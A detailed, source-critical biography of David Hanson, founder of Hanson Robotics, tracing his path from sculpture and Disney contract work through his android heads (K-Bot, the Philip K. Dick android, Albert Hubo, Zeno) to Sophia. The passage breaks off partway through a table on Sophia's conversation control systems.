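# David Hanson: a professional biography of the founder of Hanson Robotics

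## Art school, theme-park sculpture and Disney, 1988 to 2001

David Hanson (born 1969) is an American artist and roboticist who founded Hanson Robotics, the company that makes Sophia, a talking robot with a lifelike human face. He came to robotics through sculpture and theme-park work. His robots have been exhibited in museums, and there has been a long dispute over how much they do on their own. Most of the evidence about his early years comes from his own interviews and CVs, which do not always agree.

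Hanson began as a physics major at the University of North Texas, in Denton, where he spent two years in the late 1980s and left without a degree. According to *The Man Who Mistook His Girlfriend For A Robot*, a Popular Science profile (Ferber, 2003), projects outside the classroom took up his time. For one four-day party, the Disturbathon, he filled his apartment with plants, parrots, tree frogs and a running stream. His grades fell because he missed classes, and he lost his financial aid as a result and had to leave.

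Hanson leaves those two years out of the education list in his January 2013 CV, although the same CV lists his return to North Texas in 2010 to teach kinetic sculpture. The CV's text comes from Epstein Exposed's *EFTA02707019*, a third-party copy of a file that the US Justice Department released. It is the most detailed account of his work before 2002, but he wrote it to promote himself, and several of the jobs in it have no other source.

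### Film student, sculptor, part-time engineer

The Rhode Island School of Design (RISD), an art college in Providence, admitted Hanson in 1992. He graduated in 1996 with a bachelor of fine arts in film, animation and video. RISD confirmed the subject and class year in a 2018 press release, *Hanson Robotics Founder, CEO and Chief Designer David Hanson to Deliver Keynote*, and gave him an alumni award that year.

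Hanson became known for sculpted faces, but his degree was in neither sculpture nor engineering. His CV lists film work that included writing, directing and editing pieces of up to 13 minutes, and freelance camera jobs for CNN in 1993 and MTV in 1995. In an interview with Jewell (2018) for the World Intellectual Property Organization, he described the degree as focused on narrative based on artificial intelligence (AI). He learned his other skills in peripheral parts of the course.

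Hanson got much of his technical training at Brown University, RISD's neighbour in Providence, where he enrolled as a special student. His 2013 CV lists two courses in holography in 1993 and 1994 and computer science in 1995 and 1996. Ferber also mentions an AI class. For a Brown course under the computer scientist Tom Dean, Hanson wrote a term paper on "robotic party architecture", a scheme for automated rooms that would prod guests into joining a performance. He also programmed robots in a Brown AI laboratory and worked as a technical assistant to Heinrich Gerritsen, whose team designed a lighting system for the space shuttle. The system used an optical filter to spread light almost evenly, which helped with experiments and was easier on the astronauts' eyes. The team shared a NASA award for it, which Hanson dates to 1994 on one page of the CV and to 1996 on another. He studied basic electronics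 and materials science on his own.

Hanson's sculpture grew out of events and odd jobs. In 1995 he built the Primordial Ooze Bath on the RISD green, a pool 70 feet long and 40 wide that sprayed 1,200 gallons of seaweed gel over hundreds of students. According to Hanson's CV, it received favourable coverage in the Providence and national press; Ferber adds that it alienated his professors. That year he also worked with Dallas-area arts groups to stage a larger event modelled on a theme park. It had waterslides, a river, a labyrinth and a dam that opened at the climax to release 40,000 gallons of water. He had been selling his work since 1993, when he started his freelance business, David Hanson LLC, a year after arriving in Providence.

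### The head on a stalk

Hanson made his first humanoid robot, the Scuttling Head, the same year for an independent study with the RISD professor Gary Metz. He showed it at PONG, an art and technology festival that RISD and Brown students ran together. The robot was a self-portrait, with a sculpted head on a retractable five-foot stalk mounted on a wheeled rover that could travel from room to room.

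A remote operator sent control signals that made the Scuttling Head gesture, watched video from the robot, and used a two-way audio link to talk with whoever stood in front of it. Engineers call this telepresence, because the operator can act and speak through a machine in another place. An autonomous robot needs a program that chooses its next action from what its sensors pick up, and nothing in Hanson's description suggests that the head had one. Ferber gives the theme of the study as "out-of-body experiences", which fits an operator whose voice comes out of a face in another room. But Hanson told Ferber that he had always had in mind "turning a sculpture into a smart sentient being".

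Hanson told Jewell that he built his first humanoid in the early 1990s and then completed his degree, but the CV and Ferber both date the head to 1995. The 1995 date is better supported because it is tied to a specific course, professor and festival. RISD has its own interest in the story. According to the college's *Looking Ahead at Commencement* (2018), Sophia stood in for Hanson at that year's ceremony, and the robot's lines included the claim that he had built his first humanoid at RISD.

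### Sculpture for hire

After graduating, Hanson worked for the Kern Sculpture Company from 1996 to 1998. By his own account, he was lead sculptor and for a time interim head of the sculpture department, with a crew of four. He says he made more than 100 large works there for Disney, Universal Studios, Mardi Gras, casinos and resorts. In one of the first Kern jobs, in 1996, he helped to sculpt and paint crocodiles from Peter Pan and figures from Alice in Wonderland for the World of Disney shop at Walt Disney World in Florida. The team shared a first prize from the Themed Entertainment Association, a trade body.

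A theme-park sculptor first models a small version, the maquette, for the client to approve, then builds the figure at full size in foam, fibreglass or concrete, or makes a mould and casts it. Hanson lists all of these materials among his skills, along with silicone and urethane, the rubbers that animatronics shops use for skin. He reports making figures from four inches to thirty feet tall.

The best known of these commissions came through his own business. In 1998, Hanson designed and sculpted giant marlins, 14-foot seahorses, nautilus shells and light fittings for the Atlantis resort on Paradise Island in the Bahamas. His CV lists the marlins as 23 feet tall under shows and 26 feet tall under jobs, so its other details may also be imprecise. From May to September 1998, he worked on mythical creatures for Universal's Islands of Adventure, a theme park in Orlando, again as a contractor,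 this time through the firm Adirondack Scenic. The jobs overlapped, and it is unclear from the CV how much of each figure was his work.

### Inside Disney, on contract

Hanson's 2013 CV lists work from 1998 to 2001 for Walt Disney Imagineering, the division that designs and builds Disney's parks. In the entry's heading, Hanson describes the work as "contracting through TAC", an outside firm he names only by its initials.

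| Years | Work for Disney | Through |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Sculptor | Kern Sculpture Company |
| 1998 to 2000 | Sculptor for the parks | TAC |
| 1999 to 2001 | Robotics and animatronics developer, Technical Development | TAC |

Most of the sculpture went to Japan. Hanson was lead sculptor on the trees with faces and the Heffalump balloons for Pooh's Hunny Hunt, a ride at Tokyo Disneyland. He also made props and characters for two areas of Tokyo DisneySea, Mermaid Lagoon and the one based on *20,000 Leagues Under the Sea*. He lists work for Disney's California Adventure as well.

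In 1999, while still sculpting, Hanson began a second job in Technical Development, part of Disney's animatronics shop. Animatronics are motor-driven figures that imitate living things, used in theme parks and films. A typical park figure repeats a fixed sequence of movements for each audience. For small movements, builders often use a servomotor, a small motor that turns to a commanded position and holds it. A sensor measures the angle of the shaft, a circuit compares it with the command, and the motor runs until the two match. If a cord connects the shaft to the inside of a rubber face, turning the shaft a few degrees can raise an eyebrow.

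Hanson describes two projects in Technical Development. He says he led the design and construction of a walking robotic character "which would track humans and give chase", including its mechanics and electronics, and that he also wrote its AI code in C, machined parts and designed its look. If the robot worked, it was a real advance on the Scuttling Head, because it had to find a person and choose where to walk without an operator. But "would track" could describe either a plan or a result, and Hanson neither names the character nor claims that it reached a park. Ferber, who spent time with Hanson about two years after he left Disney, doesn't mention the robot. Ferber's profile says Hanson sculpted characters, researched new materials and mixed with the animatronics experts. The second project was a study of artificial muscles, for which Hanson says he built working prototypes.

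Some later biographies call Hanson an "Imagineer", Disney's word for the people of its Imagineering division, which most readers will take to mean an employee. By Hanson's own account, he was a contractor who worked there for about three years. His work may well have been the same as a staff member's, but the job entry in his CV does not support the standing with the company that the title implies. The Org's *David Hanson*, a profile on a site that publishes company staff lists, calls him "a Walt Disney Imagineer", both sculptor and technical consultant in robotics. Hanson also writes "former Walt Disney Imagineer" near the front of his CV, which records the contract near the back. A speaker biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, uses more careful wording. It places him "at Walt Disney Imagineering" as a sculptor and technical consultant, which is compatible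 with contract work. Disney later admitted Hanson Robotics to its start-up programme, in 2016.

Hanson kept making his own art while he worked at Disney. In 2001 he and David Deaney filled a Los Angeles gallery with sculpted hot tubs that visitors could use.

### Artificial muscles

In 2000, at a conference on advanced materials, Hanson heard a talk by Yoseph Bar-Cohen, a scientist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that builds planetary spacecraft. Bar-Cohen led JPL's work on electroactive polymers, plastics that change shape under voltage. JPL's *Artificial Muscles Come to Life in a Pair of Free Lectures* describes them as light, flexible strips that bend or stretch much as muscle does. Bar-Cohen and Zhang's *Electroactive Polymer Actuators and Sensors* rates them as the closest man-made match to natural muscle because they deform so much when stimulated.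 JPL's *Artificial Muscles to Be Used on Robotic Space Explorers* describes a near-term plan to use two of the strips as miniature wipers to clear dust from instrument windows on a palm-sized asteroid rover.

A strip of plastic that shortened on command would have appealed to someone who made faces, because it could lie under the skin where the muscle would be. Servomotors are hard and bulky, while a human face packs many thin muscles, some of them overlapping, into a small space.

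The materials were a long way from doing that. In December 2000, Bar-Cohen sorted them into two groups in the newsletter he edited for the field. In electronic polymers, the electric field moves electrons and the material responds directly. Ionic polymers contain an electrolyte and change shape as charged atoms or molecules migrate through them. A team at the research institute SRI International had stretched an electronic type, an acrylic film, by 380 percent, but electronic polymers in general needed high voltages. Ionic strips ran on a few volts but produced little force. In results that Bar-Cohen published in June 2001, researchers at Virginia Tech measured forces of one to five thousandths of a newton, roughly the weight of a tenth to half a gram, from small nickel-coated samples. Another of their ionic samples was too slow for a smile, taking 20 seconds to settle into position, or one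 to two seconds with feedback control. Bar-Cohen listed animatronics among the possible uses, but wrote in the December issue that he knew of no commercial product that used the polymers to produce movement.

Hanson showed Bar-Cohen his portfolio. According to Ferber, Bar-Cohen responded by inviting him to write a book chapter on how a network of artificial muscles could animate a robot. SPIE Press, the publishing arm of an optics and engineering society, released the book in March 2001, with Bar-Cohen as editor. In his CV, Hanson counts the chapter as part of his polymer study at Disney. Both accounts can be true, but they don't show whether Disney had him working on artificial muscles before he heard the talk or he got the idea from the talk.

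*Androids* (2001), a conference paper Hanson wrote with Bar-Cohen and two Italian researchers, Giovanni Pioggia and Danilo De Rossi, appeared the same month. It argued that the polymers could give the entertainment industry more realistic creatures at much lower cost, and gave examples of possible uses. It was an unusual first research paper for a sculptor with a film degree, and it brought him to the attention of the people making the materials.

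Visitors to that conference could also see an android head that Pioggia had brought from the University of Pisa. It moved its eyes and made facial expressions under wireless control. Bar-Cohen had asked for such a head as a test bed, so that anyone with a promising polymer could fit it to a face and test it. That June, Bar-Cohen reported that conventional electric motors were moving the face for the time being. Hanson's Disney work ended in 2001, and by August he was assistant to the artist Eric Swenson. Within a year he had begun a doctorate in Texas and was also building heads for Bar-Cohen. K-Bot, the head that made him well known in 2003, ran on 24 servomotors.

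## The doctorate, the first android heads and the Texas company, 2002 to 2012

In April 2002, Yoseph Bar-Cohen was preparing a presentation on robots for senior NASA staff and wanted something to show them. He sent a plastic skull to Hanson, by then a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and asked for a robot head within a week. The first head Hanson made for him, Andy-roid, had four servomotors and could make only a few expressions, which Ferber, who saw it, found unconvincing.

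K-Bot came ten months later. Hanson showed it in Denver in February 2003, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He had modelled the face on his lab assistant, Kristen Nelson. The head had 24 servomotors, two microprocessors and a movable neck made of brass plumbing parts. He bought the parts at hobby, craft and hardware shops for about $400, using his student loans. When he tapped keys on a laptop, the head looked from side to side, smiled, frowned and sneered. Newspapers and television stations on six continents ran the story.

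### How a Hanson face moves

Facial muscles pull the skin with them when they contract. Hanson went through anatomy books and noted what each major muscle does. One raises the eyebrow and wrinkles the forehead, for example, and another pulls the corner of the mouth down. He also studied the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who had classified thousands of expressions by the muscles that produce them.

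Hanson then used motors to imitate the muscles. He fixed anchors to the inside of the skin and ran nylon fishing line from them to servomotors in the skull, so that each motor pulled the skin in roughly the same direction as the muscle it imitated. A smile requires several motors to turn by the right amounts at once, so the control software has to coordinate them. Hanson spent much of his time repositioning motors and lines until the expressions looked right.

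K-Bot also had digital cameras in its eyes, but at its debut Hanson still controlled its face from a keyboard. He told reporters in Denver that new software would soon let the head mimic the people in front of it. He had obtained a trial version of face-recognition software from Eyematic, a Los Angeles company, and was commuting from Hollywood to the University of California, San Diego, to work with researchers on vision and social skills.

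The skin gave him the most trouble. His early heads wore urethane, which was too stiff and heavy for small servomotors to move. Solid rubber keeps almost the same volume when squeezed, so a cheek made of it resists bunching into a smile. Hanson developed Frubber, a soft, foam-like elastomer whose pores can collapse as the skin folds, which also leaves the motor less material to move. He and Nelson mixed 970 combinations of ingredients in a bathroom before they found one both elastic and stable.

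Hanson, who invented Frubber, claims that it takes less than one twentieth of the force that ordinary animatronic skin needs. A large reduction is plausible, because hobby-shop motors could move K-Bot's face. Skin that moves with little force also suits weak artificial muscles, and Hanson kept working on the electroactive polymers that had brought him to Bar-Cohen. Hanson Robotics' list of publications, *AI and Robotics Research*, includes his papers on polymer-driven faces from 2003 to 2013, though his best-known heads used servomotors throughout.

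### The argument over realistic faces

Most robot designers in 2002 thought Hanson was attempting the wrong thing. Their reason was the uncanny valley, a hypothesis the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori expected people to like robots more as they looked more human, until the likeness was almost perfect. At that point, he thought, people would be repelled, and they would like the robots again only when the likeness was complete.

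Cynthia Breazeal was the first to raise the objection with Hanson, at a conference in early 2002. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology she had built Kismet, a robot with huge blue eyes that no one could mistake for a person. She told Ferber that people have to accept a machine before they can relate to it socially, and that a mechanical human face that looks slightly wrong is "disquieting". One that looks real but moves wrongly, she said, would be "doubly creepy". This matters for Hanson's method because a better skin raises the standard that the motors underneath have to meet.

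Hanson told Ferber that hearing this from one of his heroes made him feel sad and defiant. He called the idea "really pseudoscientific" and thought Mori's graph was too simple, because realism depends on shape, timing, movement and behaviour, which do not fit on one axis. He also argued that lifelike faces would be useful because they would push AI researchers to combine vision, language and movement in one machine, and would let psychologists test which facial movements convey which emotion. The psychologist Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University told Ferber that there was evidence on both sides and called the debate "theological".

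Hanson tried to settle it with data. *Upending the Uncanny Valley* (Hanson, Olney and colleagues, 2005), a workshop paper for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reported two web surveys. In the first, people watched videos of two Hanson robots, a female head called Eva and a pirate. Of those who answered, 73 percent found both appealing, 85 percent thought they looked lively rather than dead, and nobody said that human-looking robots disturbed them. The second survey showed six images that ran from cartoonish to realistic and asked whether each was acceptable. The acceptance rates were 81, 81, 81, 70, 75 and 72 percent.

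The authors concluded that there was no inherent valley, since no score fell below zero. They proposed instead that people grow more sensitive as faces become more realistic, and that good design can make a face appealing at any level of realism. They called this the Path of Engagement.

The surveys are too weak to support that conclusion. The paper doesn't report how many people answered or how they were recruited. Hanson had a stake in the result because he had made both robots in the first survey. People watched on a screen and never saw a moving head in person, and someone can rate a picture "acceptable" while finding it a little creepy. The scores also drop by 11 points at the fourth image and never fully recover. That dip is far shallower than the valley Mori drew, but without a sample size nobody can tell whether it is noise.

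Later research has produced mixed results. In *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) tested the theory with the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who had built an android copy of himself, and found no support for it. But *Understanding the Uncanny* (2016), a doctoral thesis from Tufts University, found significant aversion to androids and to robots with one strikingly human feature, such as a very humanlike head. The thesis attributes this aversion to inconsistent realism and to difficulty deciding what the thing is. If that is right, Hanson was correct that one axis is too few, and Breazeal was correct that a nearly human face can put people off. A realistic head on a visibly mechanical body, which Hanson was about to build, would then be likely to put people off too.

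### The doctorate and the founding date

Hanson received his doctorate in interactive arts and engineering in 2007. Agartha Art Gallery gives the dissertation's title as *Humanizing Interfaces: an Integrative Analysis of HumanLike Robots*. The title fits the view he had been publishing since 2003 that a convincing humanlike robot needs art, mechanical engineering and AI developed together, and that such a robot can be used to study how people read one another. In the 2005 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that this work was "in its infancy". He had also studied the opposing view, writing a graduate paper in 2003 on the neural basis of the uncanny valley.

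By the time he graduated, he had been running a company for several years. In his 2013 CV, Hanson dates the founding of Hanson Robotics to March 2003, the month after K-Bot's debut. Other accounts give 2007 or 2013.

March 2003 is the best date for the start of the Texas company, though the month depends on Hanson's word. The company cannot have started in 2007, because the 2005 paper lists Hanson Robotics Inc, with a street address in Dallas, as his affiliation. The 2007 date may refer to a reorganisation, or to when he finished his degree and won a technology award from the state of Texas. The company moved to Hong Kong in 2013, and the later founding date probably refers to the Hong Kong business, Hanson Robotics Limited.

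### Philip K. Dick, rebuilt

The company became known for its robot portrait of Philip K. Dick, the science-fiction writer, who died in 1982 and whose novels are full of androids that pass for people. Hanson built the head. Andrew Olney, of the FedEx Institute of Technology in Memphis, wrote the conversation software, and laboratories at the University of Texas at Arlington and the University of Texas at Dallas also took part. The body was a mannequin in Dick's own clothes, which his estate had donated, and three computers ran the robot.

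K-Bot had responded to keystrokes, but the Dick android could hold a conversation by itself. When its software detected a face in the camera image, the robot smiled in greeting. A speech recogniser turned the visitor's words into text, a language program selected a reply, and a synthetic voice spoke it while the motors shaped the mouth. Other software compared faces with stored ones so the robot could recognise Dick's friends and family.

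The language program worked on a large store of text: 14 of Dick's most important works, four volumes of letters, four biographies and 15 interviews, speeches and short stories. It used latent semantic analysis, a method that counts which words occur in which passages and then compresses the counts, so that each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a direction. Words from similar passages end up pointing in similar directions, and the vectors of the words in a question add up to a vector for the question. To compare a question *q* with a stored reply *r*, the program took the cosine of the angle between them:

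cos θ = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

The result is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The program then went through these steps:

1. If the question's vector was very short, which suggests that the program had little to match, it handed the question to a chatterbot, a simpler program with stock replies.
2. Otherwise it assembled candidate replies, among them the 20 answers from Dick's real interviews with the best cosine scores.
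3. It estimated how likely each candidate was to be acceptable and spoke the best one.
4. If the reply did not seem like a natural place to stop, it added more.

The android's good answers were often ones that Dick had given to interviewers, which it selected because their words resembled the question. This could produce striking conversation on Dick's favourite subjects without the android understanding them. In July 2005, in Pittsburgh, the robot won first place in AAAI's Open Interaction competition.

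The head disappeared a few months later. The fullest account is in Macmillan's *A Strange Machine*, the opening chapter of David Dufty's 2012 book about the android. In December 2005, Hanson took a 5 a.m. flight from Dallas on his way to show the robot at Google's headquarters in California. He fell asleep, and when a steward woke him in Las Vegas, where he had to change planes, he took his laptop but left the head in a sports bag in the overhead compartment. He realised only at the baggage carousel in San Francisco. The head never turned up, and Hanson had to cancel his planned appearances, including publicity for the film of Dick's *A Scanner Darkly*.

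In an email that Dufty quotes from the Milwaukee *Journal Sentinel*, Hanson also put the loss in December, but on the second flight, between Las Vegas and San Francisco, whereas Dufty places it on the flight before. Both could be right if the airline found the bag in Las Vegas and sent it on, but Dufty doesn't mention this in the chapter, and his account is the more detailed. The publisher's description of the book on NetGalley (2012) puts the trip in late January 2006. December is the safer date, since Hanson and Dufty agree on it. In 2011 Hanson Robotics and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO built a replacement with 36 servomotors.

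### Einstein on legs

Oh Jun-ho, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), had a walking robot called Hubo that had no face. According to ABC News' *Robots Are Your Friends ... or They Will Be*, he wanted a familiar human face that could show expression, so he brought in Hanson, who made a head of Albert Einstein in his fifties.

The combination was possible because Hanson's heads were light and used little power. Realistic androids in Japan, such as Ishiguro's Repliee series, ran on compressed air from a separate compressor and drew up to 3.7 kilowatts. Hanson and his co-authors reported in 2005 that his robots used about ten watts. The comparison overstates his advantage, because Repliee's air supply also moved its arms and torso, but a walking robot can carry a ten-watt head more easily than it can pull a compressor. Earlier in 2005, the two teams had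 tried the idea by putting the Eva head on a Hubo body at NextFest, *Wired* magazine's technology fair.

The finished robot, Albert Hubo, stood 137 centimetres tall and weighed 57 kilograms. *Design of Android type Humanoid Robot Albert HUBO* (Oh, Hanson and colleagues, 2006) lists 28 servomotors for the face, three for the neck and 35 motors for the body. KAIST built everything below the neck.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2008), in *Control hardware integration of a biped humanoid robot with an android head*, describe Albert Hubo's head and body as two independent systems on separate computers. They add that it "may be" the first robot to put an expressive human face on a walking body. Hanson Robotics' page *Albert HUBO* states this as fact. It also places the robot's debut at the November 2005 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Seoul, but the leaders met in Busan. The page credits the robot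 with an ability to "understand and mimic" expressions, which Hanson demonstrated in a 2009 TED talk. To mimic a smile, a program has to classify the face in the camera image and set the motors to match, and "understand" overstates that process.

### Jules, Zeno and Bina48

The company's next heads went mostly to universities. Jules appeared at NextFest in 2006 and later went to the University of the West of England in Bristol. It could follow and recognise faces, and it talked using other firms' chatbot software. In 2008 Hanson Robotics made Alice for MIRALab, a group at the University of Geneva that studied how robots perceive and respond to people.

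Zeno, first shown in 2007, departed from Hanson's earlier work. He designed it as a boy with a cartoonish face, an original character rather than a portrait. He told a GQ reporter that Zeno was, at a crude guess, one to two decades from human-level intellect, and that he intended to keep adding information in the hope that the robot might "awaken". That hope explains why his company, though known for its robots' faces, kept working on their conversation.

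Zeno's conversation was poor. In GQ's *Robots Say the Damnedest Things* (2011), the journalist Jon Ronson describes meeting Zeno at an AI conference in San Francisco. Ronson asked, "Is David Hanson God?" and a monitor showed that the speech recogniser had transcribed this as "If David uncertain dogs." A programmer blamed the noise in the room. When Ronson asked whether Zeno would like hands and legs, it started to tell him a Hindu legend.

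Martine Rothblatt, who had made a fortune in satellite radio, met Hanson at a conference on transhumanism and commissioned Bina48, a robot copy of her wife, Bina. From 2007, Hanson's staff interviewed Bina on video about her memories and opinions and loaded the material into the robot. Rothblatt's foundation in Vermont, the Terasem Movement, has kept Bina48 since 2010.

Ronson questioned Bina48 for more than three hours and found most of the answers random. At first it did not reliably recognise the word "Bina". Late in the day he asked where it had grown up, and it gave a long, coherent and painful account of a brother, then began repeating sentences in a loop. A program that retrieves recorded material would be expected to answer fluently when a question matches something the real Bina had told the interviewers, and poorly otherwise. The Dick android had the same strength and weakness.

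### RoboKind, autism research and the money

In 2011 Hanson started a second Texas venture, RoboKind, to make small robots modelled on Zeno for education and autism therapy. Medical Xpress (2012) describes a two-foot version that could walk, gesture with both hands and change its expression. Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington were adapting it with Texas Instruments, a Dallas autism centre, the University of North Texas Health Science Center and Hanson Robotics, which by then had its offices in Plano. The researchers hoped to detect autism in infants and toddlers before the usual signs in speech and social behaviour became clear.

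The same year, Hanson, Mazzei and colleagues (2012) presented *Realistic Human-like Robots for Treatment of ASD, Social Training, and Research* at PETRA, a conference on assistive technology. They adapted exercises from applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that teaches skills in small rewarded steps, into scripts for a robot to deliver. The tasks were labelling and joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing. The team observed behaviour, gave out questionnaires, collected answers on an iPad and recorded heart signals. From the heart signals, they calculated the ratio of slow to fast variation in heart rhythm, a rough and disputed sign of arousal.

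The authors reported that children and adults with autism accepted the realistic robots, were not afraid of them and found them engaging. They also thought that contact with the robots "may" increase social awareness, and they called for more research on whether it works as long-term therapy. The abstract does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group. The paper's full title, in the University of Pisa's record, makes the stronger claim that robots were "Shown to" appeal to young people with autism and to increase their engagement with other people. The authors included Hanson, a colleague from his company and staff of the Dallas autism centre.

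Later trials have been less encouraging. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a 2022 review, describes a study that randomly assigned 12 autistic children to train with Zeno or with a computer. Both groups improved about equally at recognising emotions in faces. A trial this small could detect only a very large difference, so it does not rule out a benefit from the robot, but it does not show one that would justify choosing a robot over a cheaper screen.

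RoboKind's robots also needed help from an adult. In recordings used in *Differences in Spontaneous Interactions of Autistic Children*, the adult giving the session controlled Zeno from a keypad hidden under the table, and only idle movements such as blinking were automatic. This Zeno had five movable points in its face, compared with K-Bot's 24 motors. RoboKind later sold the design as Milo, with a curriculum called Robots4Autism. Science & Enterprise reported early tests by Pamela Rollins of the University of Texas at Dallas.

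The Texas company funded itself with grants and commissions. In 2006 and 2007, Hanson worked on a robot skin with built-in actuators under a National Science Foundation small-business award, and he won the Texas technology award in 2007. Customers included Rothblatt and research laboratories that wanted a face to experiment with. Frubber also had uses outside robotics, and Hanson helped develop an artificial head for testing how well respirators fit.

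According to Macmillan, the builders of the Dick android worked on it for almost a year without financial reward, using money from investors and university laboratories. Dufty puts the cost in the millions of dollars, including labour and donated software. A review of his book in Chapter 16, a Tennessee literary publication, values what Hanson left on the plane at three quarters of a million dollars.

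## Hong Kong, Ben Goertzel and Sophia, 2013 to 2018

Grants and commissions had kept the Texas company in business, but Hanson wanted to sell robots in volume, and southern China had the factories to build them cheaply. In his CV of January 2013, *David Hanson Vision Bio*, he wrote that he was already turning his research into products with the manufacturer Jetta, in China and Texas. He added that his two companies had raised more than $6 million in investment and were finishing their first mass-produced robots.

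Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI researcher, helped bring Hanson to Hong Kong. Goertzel has worked mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. He and Hanson met at a futurist conference in about 2007. Goertzel moved to Hong Kong in 2011 and began research with Gino Yu, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. In *Sophia is not AGI*, a 2020 interview on AI Podcast, he recalls inviting Hanson to speak at the university and introducing him to local investors, who funded the company's move. This may be the talk listed on Hanson's CV for December 2011, at a conference Goertzel co-chaired.

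Hanson also lists a 2012 grant from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Fund, a government scheme, with Goertzel and Yu as co-recipients. Other accounts give Hanson a smaller role. Goertzel (2021), in his CV, dates the project to 2013 and 2014, names Yu as principal investigator and himself as lead corporate sponsor, and mentions Hanson Robotics among "other firms". The grant paid six programmers to adapt Goertzel's software to toy robots. According to LittleSis' *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*, the government provided 90 percent of the money and Goertzel's company Novamente the rest, while Hanson's side supplied two RoboKind robots. The grant gave Hanson research partners in the city, but on those terms it is unlikely to have financed the move.

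Most likely, Hanson moved to Hong Kong in 2013, the company followed in stages, and its Science Park office came after May 2014. Most accounts date the move to 2013 and place the company in Hong Kong Science Park. According to an Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times in January 2018, Hanson moved in 2013 and the company settled in the park "soon after". But in May 2014 the company's office was still in Sheung Wan, on Hong Kong Island, according to Chan's South China Morning Post article *Robot expert planning to turn Hong Kong into android city*. Another article in the same newspaper, *At home, work and play, the robots are coming*, gives May 2014 as the month when Hong Kong became the company's base.

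Hanson and his chief executive, Jong Lee, told Chan that a robotics community was emerging in Hong Kong. Hanson hoped to help make the city a robotics hub and planned to use a TEDx talk that month to urge other firms to move to the Science Park. His company's immediate business would be animatronic figures for theme parks, the trade he had left in 2001. Lifelike androids for hospitals and children with special needs would take longer. In a podcast that Hanson Robotics (2018) republished from the Hong Kong Trade Development Council, Hanson named innovation, investors and affordable manufacturing as the city's attractions. The council's job is to promote Hong Kong, but Goertzel's account supports what Hanson said about investors and manufacturing.

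### Two routes to the same goal

Goertzel became chief scientist in 2014. Hanson made the characters and faces, and Goertzel led a team of scientists and programmers who worked on the AI and other software. He also helped run MindCloud, a spin-off that developed control software for robots and other agents.

Both men wanted to build a benevolent AGI. Goertzel wanted to find an algorithm that could absorb the complex patterns of human values. Hanson thought a machine should look people in the eye and win their affection, so that it could learn to care for them in return. He wanted his robots to be a platform where any researcher could try out AI programs, such as OpenCog, the open-source AGI project Goertzel launched in 2008. Goertzel said on a podcast that Hanson liked OpenCog, but "it's my thing. It's not his."

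OpenCog combines several kinds of AI in one system. One component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws conclusions from uncertain statements. Another, OpenPsi, chooses what to do next. It holds a set of goals, each with an "urge level" that measures how much the goal matters at that moment, and a set of rules of this form:

Context + Action → Goal Satisfaction

The program finds the rules that fit the current context and selects the actions that best satisfy the most urgent goals. In a conversation, the context is what the person has just said or how their face looks, and the action is a reply or a facial expression. People still have to write the rules and most of the replies.

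In 2017 Goertzel, Hanson and the blockchain specialist Simone Giacomelli founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers can offer AI programs for others to use. The marketplace would run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and the founders planned for many copies of Sophia to use its programs. That November, Sophia appeared at the Web Summit in Lisbon as "Chief Humanoid" of both Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET, according to Wikipedia's *Ben Goertzel*. But in a 2018 blog post, Goertzel wrote that his work on Sophia did not yet involve SingularityNET extensively.

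Goertzel's CV lists him as chief scientist until 2019 and as an adviser until 2020. The Next Web's *All Articles By Ben Goertzel and Alexey Potapov* dates the change to early 2019. He says he stepped back because blockchain work took up his time. He also says Sophia's job conflicted with his research. For AGI he would have built a robot toddler that learned words from what it saw, but Sophia had to talk fluently about sport, the weather or the conference that had booked it, which pushed the team towards hand-written rules.

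### Han, Disney and Professor Einstein

Hanson Robotics first showed Han, a male android, at a Hong Kong electronics fair in 2015. The South China Morning Post reported that the company was developing Han and Sophia for use with elderly people and people with autism. In 2016 Goertzel's team had Han work through simple syllogisms using OpenCog's logic component. Goertzel called the logic "trivial" and the demonstration mostly an exercise in getting the parts to work together.

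Hanson had once sculpted for Disney through an outside contractor. Disney later chose Hanson Robotics as one of nine companies for its 2016 Accelerator, a programme for start-ups, and Disney's venture capital arm also bought a stake in the company. By January 2018, Hanson Robotics was building a robot of a Disney character.

Professor Einstein, a shoebox-sized educational robot, went on sale in 2017 for about $200. The company told the Associated Press that it sold thousands a year and was earning revenue, but would not say whether it made a profit. At the retail price, sales of 5,000 would bring in $1 million before the cost of making and selling the robots, a small sum for a firm with about 50 staff. In September 2018 Hanson told Jewell that the business model was to rent, lease and maintain robots, which made a famous robot valuable even if few customers bought one.

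### Sophia's face and body

Hanson Robotics switched Sophia on in February 2016 and showed it to the public a month later at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. Hanson modelled the face partly on the actress Audrey Hepburn and called the robot his masterpiece. Like his earlier heads, Sophia used Frubber skin and motors. He told Jewell that the skin, mechanics and expression software had taken about eight years, which would mean the work began in Texas.

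Sophia had cameras in its eyes and a depth sensor in its chest. Its makers added to the body over time and had built about a dozen copies by January 2018. That month Sophia first walked in public, at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, on legs from the South Korean firm Rainbow Robotics. The Associated Press described it as "shuffling slowly". Hanson later said Sophia could walk for two hours on a smooth, flat floor and deal a hand of baccarat in 18 seconds with over 99 percent accuracy. Both are narrow skills in controlled settings, and he presented the card dealing that way.

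### How Sophia held a conversation

In his explanations of the software, Goertzel consistently said that the company had three ways to control Sophia and chose among them to suit the occasion.

| Control system | Where the words came from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline editor | A person wrote them in advance | Speeches, and some interviews with questions known beforehand |
| Chatbot | A program chose from a large stock of prewritten replies, and sometimes took text from the internet or generated it | Live conversation |
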